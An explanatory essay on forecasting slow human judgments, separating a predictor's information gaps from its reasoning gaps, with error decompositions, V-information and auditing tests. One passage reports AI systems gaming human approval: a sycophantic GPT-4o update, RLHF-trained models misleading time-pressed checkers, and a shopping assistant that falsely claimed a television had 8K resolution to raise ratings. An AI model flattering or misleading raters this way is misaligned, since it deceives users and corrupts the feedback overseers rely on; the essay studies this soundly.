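# Information gaps and reasoning gaps in slow human judgments

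## What is a slow judgment, and what can deliberation add to a fast one?

A slow judgment is one that a person reaches after extended thinking, research or consultation, such as a jury's verdict or a doctor's advice after a full examination. A fast judgment is a quick answer to the same question, given in roughly thirty seconds or less. The two often agree. When they differ, most people would rather act on the slow one. Some machine learning researchers have tried to build models that forecast slow judgments, so that people don't have to do the slow work every time.

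The terms "fast" and "slow" come from a project that the University of Oxford ran with Ought, a research organisation. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) set thirty seconds as a rough cutoff for fast judgments. "Slow" is defined even less precisely. In the paper's data, people gave their slow answers after at most four to eight minutes, but other descriptions of the project mention five hours or five days.

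Evans, the project's lead researcher, set the problem out more formally in a set of workshop slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*. In the slides, x is a question, h(x; t) is the guess that a person called Alice makes about it after time t, and h\*(x) is Alice's judgment after long deliberation and research. The input is the text of the question, which both Alice and the model see. The model, or predictor, must forecast h\*(x). A label is a recorded answer that the predictor learns from.

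The target is Alice's judgment, which may differ from the truth. Evans chose this target for two reasons. Many of the slow judgments worth predicting depend on preferences, such as whether a lecture is useful to a particular student. Even on factual questions, the labels are experts' opinions, and some of them are wrong.

### A whale and a budget

Evans and colleagues asked volunteers, among other things, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They forbade looking it up, which would have made the task trivial, so volunteers had to estimate. A volunteer might treat the whale as a tube 25 metres long and three metres across, with a volume of about 175 cubic metres, and then halve that because whales taper. Animals weigh about as much as the same volume of water, a tonne per cubic metre, so the whale would weigh nearly 90,000 kg. That is well above 50,000 kg, so the answer is no. The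 estimate is decent, since Voices in the Sea's *The Blue Whale* puts the maximum weight at 72,000 to 136,000 kg.

No new fact arrived while the volunteer was working this out. But the volunteer did need some old ones. A person with no idea how long a blue whale is can sit there for an hour and get nowhere, so "thinking alone" always means thinking plus whatever the thinker already remembers. (Looking it up is not entirely trivial either. NOAA Fisheries' *Blue Whale* lists northern whales at "over 100,000 pounds", or about 45,000 kg, and Antarctic ones at more than 330,000 pounds, or about 150,000 kg. A reader who stopped at the first figure could easily give the wrong answer.)

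The second example is a claim about state spending. In 2012 Mitt Romney, then running for US president, said that as governor of Massachusetts he had not merely slowed the growth of government but "actually cut it". Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* and Evans's slides both use this claim to explain what a slow judgment is. A person can make a little progress on it just by thinking. Politicians exaggerate and state budgets usually grow, so the claim is perhaps more likely false than true. In the slides, Alice gives the claim a 50% chance of being true after twenty seconds and 25% after nine minutes, and she reaches 0% only after the full research.

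For the PolitiFact fact-check *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*, Jacobson (2012) obtained the state's spending totals from the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation. Spending rose about 24%, from $22.47 billion in fiscal 2002, the last budget before Romney took office, to $27.92 billion in fiscal 2007, the last one he influenced. Nobody could have worked out those totals from the wording of the claim.

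After looking up the numbers, Jacobson still had to decide what "cut" meant, and the verdict depended on that decision. After inflation, spending had *fallen* by about 0.3 percent over the same five years, so Romney was right on one reasonable measure. Jacobson used raw dollars because Romney hadn't qualified the claim, and rated it False. Most real slow judgments probably combine looking up information and reasoning in this way.

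In the interview, Romney went on to say that his administration had pulled back on the state's spending, but the quotation in the slides and on Ought's page stops before that sentence. Someone who sees only the short version cannot be sure that Romney meant spending rather than, for example, the number of state employees. What the dataset's builder includes in the input therefore changes what a person or a model would have to find out.

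### Two things deliberation adds, and two gaps

Extra time lets a person reason more about the information they already have. It also lets them collect outside evidence, meaning relevant facts that are not in the input, such as facts from a budget table or an expert's reply.

A predictor's *reasoning gap* is the part of its error that more or better computation over the information it already has would remove. Its *information gap* is the part that only facts missing from both the input and the predictor could remove. A predictor that learned the length of a blue whale and the density of water in training, but still gives a 60% chance that the whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, has a reasoning gap. Now suppose a predictor that has never seen a Massachusetts budget gives Romney's claim a 40% chance of being true, and Alice gives it 0% after researching it. If weighing how state budgets usually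 move more carefully would have lowered the predictor's forecast to 20%, its reasoning gap is 20 percentage points and its information gap is the remaining 20.

Both gaps depend on the predictor, so the same question can produce different gaps in different models. A large language model trained on much of the web may well have learned the contents of Jacobson's article. A model's stored knowledge is the set of facts it holds from training and can use without looking anything up. If that includes the article, the model has almost no information gap on the Romney question. It would still have one on a claim about a state budget published this morning.

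### Why this is not System 1 and System 2

Evans and colleagues classify judgments as fast or slow by how long they take and whether they use external information, not by the underlying mental process. In a footnote, they acknowledge a similarity to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which distinguishes System 1 (intuitive thinking) from System 2 (reflective thinking), but they don't equate the two distinctions. They point out that a fast judgment can come from quick analysis.

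The psychologists Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define reflective or "Type 2" processing by its demands on working memory and by cognitive decoupling, which is roughly the ability to reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from what one believes. (This is Jonathan Evans, not Owain Evans of the Oxford project.) Type 2 processing is typically slower, but speed is not part of the definition. They list the belief that fast processing must be intuitive as one of their field's fallacies, and both have stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2.

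So a judgment's speed doesn't determine whether it involved Type 1 or Type 2 thinking. A volunteer who does the whale arithmetic in twenty seconds has done Type 2 work and produced a fast judgment. Someone who reads budget tables for an hour and then goes with a hunch has produced a slow judgment that involved a good deal of Type 1 thinking. The more important difference here is that none of the attributes in Evans and Stanovich's table concerns where a person's facts came from. Fetching a budget table is not a kind of thinking, so a theory of kinds of thinking doesn't cover it. The distinction between information gaps and reasoning gaps depends on keeping fetching facts separate from thinking about them.

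### Why anyone wants to predict slow judgments

The first reason is that slow judgments take a long time to collect. Ought estimates that one could take five hours of deliberation and research. At that rate, a million labels would take five million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work. Clicks and likes take almost no time, and websites already have enormous numbers of them.

Careful labels are still scarce. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark of 92 pairs for which experienced researchers compared AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. *TASTE* reports 77% agreement among humans and 60% for the AI model Fable 5. Even these labels may not be very slow. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at LessWrong estimated about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

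Because slow labels are so expensive, the obvious shortcut is to train on cheap, fast ones, which Evans's slides say may work at first because quick approval and careful approval are correlated. Evans predicts that the correlation will weaken as a system gets better at winning quick approval. Evans and colleagues give the example of a video lecture that looks useful at a glance but turns out to be full of errors once somebody tracks down its sources. A recommender that learns from clicks gets no signal to avoid such a lecture.

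Something like this happened in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much weight on short-term feedback and describes the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". That is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, though, and two experiments examined the problem more closely.

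Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of rewarding a model for answers that people approve of. They then gave people three minutes to check each of the models' answers to questions about long passages. After training, people approved of more answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In one version of the experiment, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. They had the passage in front of them, but it was about 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, so they didn't have time to read it all. Haste in the training labels can't fully explain why the trained model learned to mislead people, because the reward in that version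 came from a model of human evaluators who had worked without a time limit.

In the other experiment, the raters lacked facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant that could see a table of product features hidden from its customers. When customers rated the conversation straight away, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, meaning that they would have done better to buy nothing. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. Ratings given after customers learned how the purchase turned out largely fixed this problem. A language model played the customers during training, which is a limitation, but a study with human participants also favoured the later ratings. An extra hour of thought would probably not have helped the first group of customers,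 because they were missing information about the product.

The second, more ambitious reason to predict slow judgments is that an AI system could act on the predictions directly. Evans's slides point to a proposal of this kind by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Hugh hardly ever does the rating himself, the hypothetical Hugh can spend hours on a decision that the real one would never have time for, and can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Christiano does not want the imagined deliberation to run forever, because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities in strange ways, so a few hours seems safer. Evans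 and colleagues think that building AI to imitate human decisions is promising only if it imitates the deliberate ones. Ought also saw the project as practice for amplification and distillation, a larger scheme that would give a person many helpers and then train a fast model to predict the result.

Christiano's list mixes things that help Hugh think with things that tell Hugh something new. An older text, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), separates them. It proposes that a very powerful AI be told to act on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", along with several further conditions. Yudkowsky illustrates "knew more" with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. He illustrates "thought faster" with someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would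 see a simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky stretches "faster" to include thinking smarter or with more computing power, which brings it very close to the computation that closes a reasoning gap.

Yudkowsky's diamond example applies well to labels and predictors, though he was not writing about them. To work out what Fred would want, the AI in the example uses a model of Fred's mind and its own knowledge of where the diamond is. Without that knowledge, it could simulate Fred perfectly for any length of time and still not know which box to hand over.

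The two gaps need different remedies. If a predictor does badly on whale questions although it has the relevant facts, its developers can let it compute for longer or train it to reason better, and should expect improvement. If it does badly on budget claims because it lacks the budget figures, these measures will help very little. The developers would have to put the figures into the input or give the model a way to find them. Failing that, they should want a forecast that reflects the model's uncertainty. They can't tell from a raw error score which gap is causing the errors.

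## Why can a model that sees only the input not predict every slow judgment?

Suppose eighteen governors have each said "I cut state spending", and a predictor receives only that sentence, without the governor's name. After looking up the budgets, people give the claim a 95% chance of being true for the eleven governors who did cut spending, and a 5% chance for the seven who did not. The predictor gets the same input each time, so it gives the same forecast for all eighteen, however long it thinks about the sentence, and no single forecast is close to both 95% and 5%.

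A little algebra turns this into a general limit and splits a predictor's average error into a part that better reasoning can reduce and a part that it can't.

### Splitting the error

Let X be the input, S the slow judgment (a number between 0 and 1) and f(X) the predictor's forecast. If the predictor has useful stored knowledge, one can count it as part of X, and the algebra stays the same. E[...] means the average over all the cases the predictor will face, and E[S|X] means the average slow judgment among cases that share the input X. The error in a single case is then

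S − f(X) = (S − E[S|X]) + (E[S|X] − f(X))

Squaring this gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product, and the product averages to zero. Among cases that share an input, the right-hand bracket is a fixed number. The left-hand bracket is each case's deviation from the group's own average, and such deviations cancel out. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) goes through the same step for yes-or-no outcomes. What remains is

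E[(S − f(X))²] = E[Var(S|X)] + E[(E[S|X] − f(X))²]

where Var(S|X) is the variance of the slow judgments among cases with the same input.

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calls E[Var(S|X)] the irreducible error and the other term the learning error. Irreducible error is the spread of slow judgments around their average when the input is the same. The forecast f doesn't appear in it, so a bigger network or a longer chain of reasoning doesn't change it. Learning error is the distance between the forecast and that average. Better reasoning or better learning, for example from more labels, reduces it.

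Learning error and irreducible error don't match the two gaps perfectly. Some learning error comes from too few labels rather than too little computation, and some irreducible error comes from people who read the same evidence and still disagree.

Lundberg and colleagues studied predictions of teenagers' school grades rather than slow judgments, but their cases illustrate irreducible error. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict children's grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey variables collected between birth and age 9. The best model scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means doing no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families and learned of events that no model could have inferred from the data. One girl's father had died after the last survey that the models could use. A boy predicted to average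 3.15 reported 1.75, because that term he was attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games.

Another girl had chosen "not very close", the lowest option available, when asked about her mother. That answer grouped her with children whose relationships were much less violent than hers. An input can therefore cover the right subject but be too coarse to distinguish such different cases.

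Adding more to the input can help, but it can also increase the learning error. The researchers already had nearly 13,000 variables, far too many to learn all their combinations from 2,121 children. They can't tell from forty interviews how much of the total error came from each term.

### The governors and the whale, in numbers

In the governors example, the average slow judgment is 11/18 × 0.95 + 7/18 × 0.05 = 0.6. A predictor that always answers 0.6 has no learning error. Its average squared error is still 11/18 × 0.35² + 7/18 × 0.55², or about 0.19, and every other forecast does worse. A model that imitated the researchers by picking 0.95 or 0.05 at random, in the same proportions, would have twice that error.

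Suppose we reverse the whale question from the previous section to ask whether a blue whale weighs *more* than 50,000 kg, and everyone who does the arithmetic carefully answers 0.95. The slow judgments then have no spread, so the irreducible error is zero. A predictor that answers 0.6 has a squared error of 0.35² = 0.1225, all of which is learning error. If the predictor already has the length of a whale and the density of water, doing the calculation removes all of this error.

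| Forecast | Average squared error on the governors | Squared error on the whale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.1925 | 0.1225 |
| 0.95 | 0.3150 | 0 |

Moving from 0.6 to 0.95 is right for the whale question but wrong for the governors question. If a model trained to reason for longer becomes more confident whenever it reasons, it will improve on questions like the first and get worse on questions like the second. An overall score doesn't show this difference. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, a predictor that always answers 0.6 has an average error of 0.1575. The best possible predictor would still have an error of about 0.096, which can't be worked out from the 0.1575 alone.

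### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a more general version of the limit, which doesn't depend on squared error. It starts from the mutual information between X and S, written I(X; S), which is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about S, usually measured in bits.

Suppose a model writes a hundred pages of notes about the input before it answers, and call the notes Z. The model produced Z from X, perhaps with some random choices along the way, so once X is known, Z has no further connection to S. The data processing inequality states that in this situation

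I(Z; S) ≤ I(X; S)

Processing the input, for however long, cannot add information about the slow judgment. The governors' sentence is the same every time, so it contains no information about which governors cut spending, and neither do the hundred pages. The researchers' verdict has about 0.96 bits of uncertainty both before and after the model writes. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) points out that this remaining uncertainty, called the conditional entropy, limits the score that a predictor giving probabilities can achieve, just as the variance limits squared error.

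Processing can still help a classifier that has to learn. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that processing can't help an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities. They then study a classifier that learns to separate two overlapping clouds of points by assigning each new point to the cloud whose estimated centre is nearer. Reducing the number of dimensions, while keeping the direction that separates the clouds, lowers this classifier's error for any finite number of training examples. (The proof relies on an approximation that is accurate when there are many dimensions.) The reduction removes variation that makes the centres harder to estimate, so it lowers learning error, in the terms used above, without adding information about which cloud a point belongs to.

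### Why an encrypted message breaks the picture

The inequality concerns how much information is present and ignores how hard it is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with messages intercepted from an opponent who uses RSA, an encryption scheme with a public key for locking messages. The encrypted text and the public key together determine the original message, so by the standard measure the encrypted text contains as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does. But someone with an ordinary computer and no private key can get practically nothing from it.

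That reader has a pure reasoning gap, which is zero under the standard measure. The whale is a smaller example of the same problem. In terms of mutual information, someone who knows the whale's dimensions already has the answer before doing any arithmetic.

A one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so no computer, however powerful, can recover the original without the key. This is an information gap, although to someone with a laptop, the one-time pad message and the RSA message both look like random characters.

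An unreadable message can also become readable without changing. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that each had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography used to secure the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were always there. Some encrypted traffic recorded last year may now be easier to read.

### V-information

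Xu and colleagues' solution is to measure information relative to a reader. They start with a predictive family V, the set of models that the reader is able to use. Each model takes an input, or no input, and returns probabilities for the possible answers. The family must also allow the reader to ignore the input, so that an unhelpful input does no harm. The V-entropy of S given X is the lowest average surprise that any model in the family can achieve:

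H_V(S|X) = inf E[−log f[X](S)], taken over all f in V

Here f[X](S) is the probability that the model f, after seeing X, gave to the judgment people actually reached. V-information is the improvement that comes from seeing the input, with ∅ standing for no input:

I_V(X → S) = H_V(S|∅) − H_V(S|X)

If the family V contains every possible function, V-entropy and V-information equal ordinary entropy and mutual information. Shrinking V never lowers the V-entropy. We can therefore write a reasoning gap in bits as H_V(S|X) − H(S|X), where H(S|X) is the ordinary conditional entropy, the uncertainty about S that would remain even for a reader who could use any function of X.

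Computation can increase V-information. If the models in V can read English but can't break codes, encrypted messages have almost no V-information about an opponent's plans, but the decrypted messages have plenty. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad et al., 2024) stresses that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any.

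Unlike ordinary mutual information, V-information is fairly easy to estimate. Zhang and colleagues train one model with the input and one without it, then compare the probabilities the two models give the correct answers on new examples. For a small language model classifying tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, the tweets contained 0.649 bits of usable information about the label. A list of offensive words alone gave 0.563 bits, so the rest of each tweet added very little for this model. A stronger model might well extract more from it.

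Measuring the value of reasoning is confusing without a notion like this. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) defines the usefulness of a chain of reasoning Z as H(Y|X) − H(Y|X, Z), where X is the question and Y is the correct answer. If these were ordinary entropies, the result would be zero for every chain a model wrote from the question alone. It can be nonzero because the entropies describe a limited model's uncertainty, which can also fall when the reasoning leads the model to a wrong answer.

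V-entropy still doesn't distinguish a missing fact from a calculation that is too hard. Both increase H_V(S|X), and nobody knows H(S|X) well enough to subtract it. The neuroscience paper *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* reports the same problem in a simple simulated student that learns from a teacher. The part of the teacher's rule that the student's architecture couldn't represent acted like noise, and so did relevant inputs that the student couldn't observe.

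### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make two other criticisms of V-entropy in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. V-entropy limits how long a model may take to answer but not how long it takes to find the model, so the best model in the family may be one that nobody could train. It also measures only what stays unpredictable, not what a model had to learn to predict the rest.

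They fix a time limit T and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate similar data, within that limit. From these they choose the program P\* that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(data)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. The *time-bounded entropy* is the encoding term for P\*, the part of the data that still looks random. The *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity") is |P\*|, the amount of structure worth learning. To apply the idea to labels, one gives the program the inputs and has it assign probabilities to the slow judgments.

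Finzi and colleagues tried this on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that repeatedly update according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict a row after 48 updates from the starting row. The starting row completely determines the final one, so ordinary conditional entropy is zero and there is no information gap. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, with little epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and had a lot to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the final rows had the highest time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Someone who saw only the rule 30 training curve could easily conclude, wrongly, that the input was missing information.

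In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues removed h cells from the starting row and had models predict the result of four updates under rule 30. With enough training, the models' error fell to h bits, exactly the amount hidden, and stayed there. Reaching that level took computation that grew exponentially with h. This is the cleanest demonstration of both gaps in this literature, but it was only possible because the experimenters knew how much they had hidden, which nobody knows for a budget claim.

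Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues can only estimate it, which they do by training neural networks. Their simpler method, roughly the area under the training curve above its final level, typically gives estimates several times higher than their more rigorous one, although the two usually rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method gives a low-compute signal that one could train a model on directly. The main limitation for slow judgments, which V-entropy shares, is that at any fixed time limit, time-bounded entropy does not distinguish missing facts from calculations that take too long.

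### What the limit does not imply

The irreducible error depends on how much the slow judgments vary once the input is known. Evidence can be missing from the input and still be easy to guess. If 99 out of every 100 governors who claimed to have cut spending had really done so, the irreducible error would drop from 0.19 to about 0.008, even though the budgets would still be missing from the input.

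A model can predict a fair amount about evidence that its input doesn't contain. Laboratory experiments are a good test of this, because nobody can deduce a measured result with certainty from a description of the setup. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave AI agents the setups of real experiments and asked them to rank the candidates by outcome, for example by how much of a chemical each reaction would yield. The agents could search the web and run simulations, but were not allowed to look up the results. On published experiments, the best agent's rankings had an average correlation of 0.478 with the measurements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On sixteen tasks from unpublished experiments, whose results no model could have memorised, twelve of the thirteen agents did significantly better than chance.

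Letting GPT-6 Astra run 4.8 times longer brought no detectable improvement. This is weak evidence that the agents had reached the limit of what the setups allow, because more time doesn't close a reasoning gap if it is spent on the wrong calculation. The agents agreed with one another more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), which Tu and colleagues take as a sign of shared bad assumptions, although agents that had all found the best possible forecast would show the same pattern. Tu and colleagues' reading of individual runs makes shared bad assumptions more likely, since the weaker runs often simulated quantities that didn't determine the result, or threw away good early drafts.

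The limit also varies from question to question, and people can partly tell which questions are predictable. In *SciPredict* (2026), another test of predicting experiments, human experts answered about 20% of questions correctly. They got 80% right among the questions they had judged predictable and 5% among those they had judged unpredictable. The models in the test were much worse at identifying which questions they could answer.

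Averages are another exception, because an average judgment may be predictable when a single one is not. A model that knows nothing about individual governors can forecast the average verdict over many of them very accurately. But if a hundred people check the same governor's budget, they all find the same figures, so their average will be near 0.95 or near 0.05 and is just as hard to predict as one person's answer. Averaging over researchers makes the result easier to predict only if their differences are independent of one another.

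*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) uses the same decomposition to argue that language models could replace some experiments on people. Individual answers vary, but in principle a good enough model can approach the average answer in each experimental condition. Yang's result includes a bias that more training data won't remove unless the model is flexible enough, and such biases can be large in practice. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models that imitated particular survey participants. Their answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the participants' real answers. The average answers were also off, by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of 164 outcomes.

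The word "irreducible" can also mislead. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to calling outcomes unpredictable without saying which information the predictor had. Lundberg and colleagues open by asking why some life outcomes are difficult to predict, and Yan and Rahal reply that these outcomes are difficult to predict from what researchers can currently measure. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since Lundberg and colleagues also hold that changing the task can lower irreducible error. But Yan and Rahal are right that the qualification matters. If the input also includes each governor's name, a model that has memorized the state budgets no longer has any irreducible error on those eighteen claims.

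## How can one tell whether a predictor lacks information or reasoning?

A printed table could list the exact text of every claim PolitiFact has checked, with the verdict next to it. Anyone who looked up a claim would get the verdict with no error and no reasoning. The table uses only the input, so mathematically it is a function of the input, as a neural network is. It therefore seems to beat the limit from the previous section, that no function of the input can get below the irreducible error.

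The limit still holds but needs a more careful statement. No predictor, not even a table, could tell the eighteen governors apart, because their inputs were identical. Real claims usually come with a speaker and a date, so each input is unique and has one verdict. Var(S|X) is then zero, and so is the irreducible error, even for claims about budgets that a predictor has never seen. But this only means that some function of the input gives all the right verdicts, and somebody would have to look up those verdicts to write the function down as a table.

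A useful limit therefore has to include what went into building the predictor. Let D stand for everything the predictor learned from, and write its forecast as f(X, D). Then

E[(S − f(X, D))²] ≥ E[Var(S|X, D)]

The variance now covers the different ways the budgets could have turned out, as far as the question and the training material leave this open. For the table, D includes the verdicts, so the right-hand side is zero. For a model that learned from text without any Massachusetts budgets, it is well above zero. (V-information behaves in the same way: if the family V includes the finished table, no uncertainty remains.)

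Testers can check for memorised answers by rewording the claims. A lookup table fails when the wording changes, but a model that has the facts and reasons from them should still do well, provided that people don't find the new wording harder. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied this check to six models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell when the wording changed, most sharply in the subjects with the most signs of leaked exam questions. Five of the six models could also reproduce questions and answer options almost word for word.

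### One claim, three models

Suppose three models are given Romney's claim that he cut state spending, with his name attached, and none of them can search the web.

- **No figures.** This model's training text ends before Jacobson's 2012 fact-check and contains nothing about Massachusetts budgets. Like the predictor in the first section that had never seen such a budget, it has an information gap that no amount of thinking would close.
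- **The article.** This model's training text includes the fact-check, and the model has stored the verdict. It has no gap.
- **The figures only.** This model's training text includes the two spending totals, in separate documents, but not the fact-check. The model has to recall both, match them to the right years and compare them. If it doesn't do this, it has a reasoning gap.

Suppose that the model with no figures and the model with the figures only both give the claim a 40% chance of being true at first glance. Alice's slow judgment is 0%, so both have a squared error of 0.16. Extra thinking could remove nearly all of the error in the model that has the figures, but only some of it in the other. (Even the model with the figures must still settle on raw dollars rather than inflation-adjusted ones. It might infer this from other PolitiFact articles.)

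Models often seem to have the facts needed to judge a claim without having seen the verdict. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims that fact-checkers wrote about after the training cutoffs of six models. Some of the models' own fact-checks still closely matched the professional ones. Some claims concerned old events or established policies, and others were newly worded but could be settled by combining several older facts.

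A model that has stored the fact-checking article is a more idealised case. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and October 2024. The articles were on the public web, many of them for over a decade. Without any documents, GPT-4o chose PolitiFact's label for only 27% of claims, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire" plus an option for too little information. So a model may be unable to recall an article's verdict even when the article is public and probably in its training text.

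As a shortcut, testers often compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, and attribute the difference to stored knowledge. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that every model with enough questions settled before its cutoff was more accurate on them, by 5 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 26 percentage points (Claude Sonnet). Much of what looked like better forecasting was probably recall, since the gap between cloud-hosted and locally run models also shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions that the models could not have memorised.

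But *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found the reverse in fact-checking. GPT-4o correctly judged 72.57% of claims from before its cutoff and 80.45% of later ones. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference for GPT-4o on chemistry questions, with 68.5% correct for papers published before the cutoff and 68.0% for later ones.

These results are compatible. To report how an event turned out, a model needs a fact that didn't exist before the event. A new political claim may be about an old event, and a newly published chemistry result may follow from old chemistry. The later claims may also have been easier. So the date of a question is a poor guide to whether a model has the facts it needs.

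### When the model knows more than the person

Sometimes the model has the relevant fact and the person doesn't. This matters because the target is the person's judgment, right or wrong.

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with an experienced professor of organic and medicinal chemistry on 600 multiple-choice questions. On questions within his field, the professor got 94.1% right and the model 70.6%. On questions outside it, the professor got 42.3% right and the model 84.6%.

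Nobody asked GPT-5.4 to predict the professor's answers, but a predictor that always gave the correct answer would be wrong about him on 57.7% of the questions outside his field. Improving the predictor's chemistry could make it worse at predicting his answers. It would need information about which topics he hadn't studied and which wrong answers he would find tempting.

In Yudkowsky's diamond example, the AI has to know where the diamond is to work out what Fred would want. Here the predictor has to work out which box Fred would pick without that knowledge, and it lacks information about Fred. If the professor spent a few days reading about the unfamiliar topics, his answers would presumably move closer to the correct ones, and a predictor that is better at chemistry would then have an advantage.

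### Do experts see something that the algorithm doesn't?

A direct way to look for an information gap is to find cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish and check whether experts can. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test. For each case, the test needs the algorithm's input X, the expert's decision, and the eventual outcome.

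1. Sort the cases into pairs with identical inputs, or inputs as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors that the experts made across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two expert decisions, so that each case gets the decision made for the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions did at least as well as the real ones.

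If the experts used only what is in X, it shouldn't matter which of two cases with the same X got which decision, so the shuffled decisions should do as well as the real ones about half the time. If the shuffled decisions almost never do as well, the experts must have used something outside X that helps predict the outcome. Special intuition about X couldn't produce this result, because any rule based only on X treats the two cases alike.

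Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine items, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Admission counted as the right decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned within 30 days.

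By ordinary measures, the doctors did no better than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% turned out to need it, and 55% of their decisions were right. A rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 was right 60% of the time and admitted 98% of the patients who needed it, compared with 99% for the doctors. Someone comparing accuracy alone might conclude that the doctors had nothing to add.

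The swapping test gave a different result. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine items, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased errors in 42 pairs, reduced them in only 2, and made no difference in the other 956. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions did as well as the real decisions. So the doctors had useful information that the score lacked. Alur and colleagues suggest this could include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. Blood thinner use is not among the nine items and may not be in the medical record.

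The test shows that an information gap exists but doesn't measure its size. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs provided any evidence, partly because doctors admitted nearly everyone. A negative result would be hard to interpret, since the experts might have extra information and use it badly. The method also assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes, which is doubtful in a hospital. Here a separate specialist usually decided whether to perform an urgent procedure, which reduces the problem.

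The test is hard to apply to slow judgments because two questions rarely have the same text, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't suit complicated inputs. But they mention a variant that matches cases on the algorithm's own prediction. A tester could pair questions that a model gave the same forecast, such as 40%, and check whether one researcher's verdicts help predict another's within the pairs.

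When paired questions share a forecast but not the full input, a positive result could mean either gap, because the model may have given both questions the same forecast by failing to use information in its input. Where it is also possible to pair questions that share the full input, the two tests can be compared. If experts add something in the first test but not the second, the model is probably failing to use information it already has.

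### Adding facts to see which errors disappear

One can also supply the missing facts and check which errors go away. Chen and colleagues did this with chemistry questions. Each question shows a picture of a molecule or reaction, describes an observed effect and offers four explanations, each based on a different part of the picture. The right answer comes from the published paper that reported the effect.

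GPT-5.4 got 140 of 600 questions wrong. A chemist read its reasoning and sorted the errors into three types. Ten were perception errors, in which the model misread the picture. Thirty were knowledge errors, in which it lacked the chemical knowledge that connects a feature to its effect. The other 100 were attribution errors, in which it read the picture correctly and had the relevant chemical knowledge but chose the wrong feature as the main cause.

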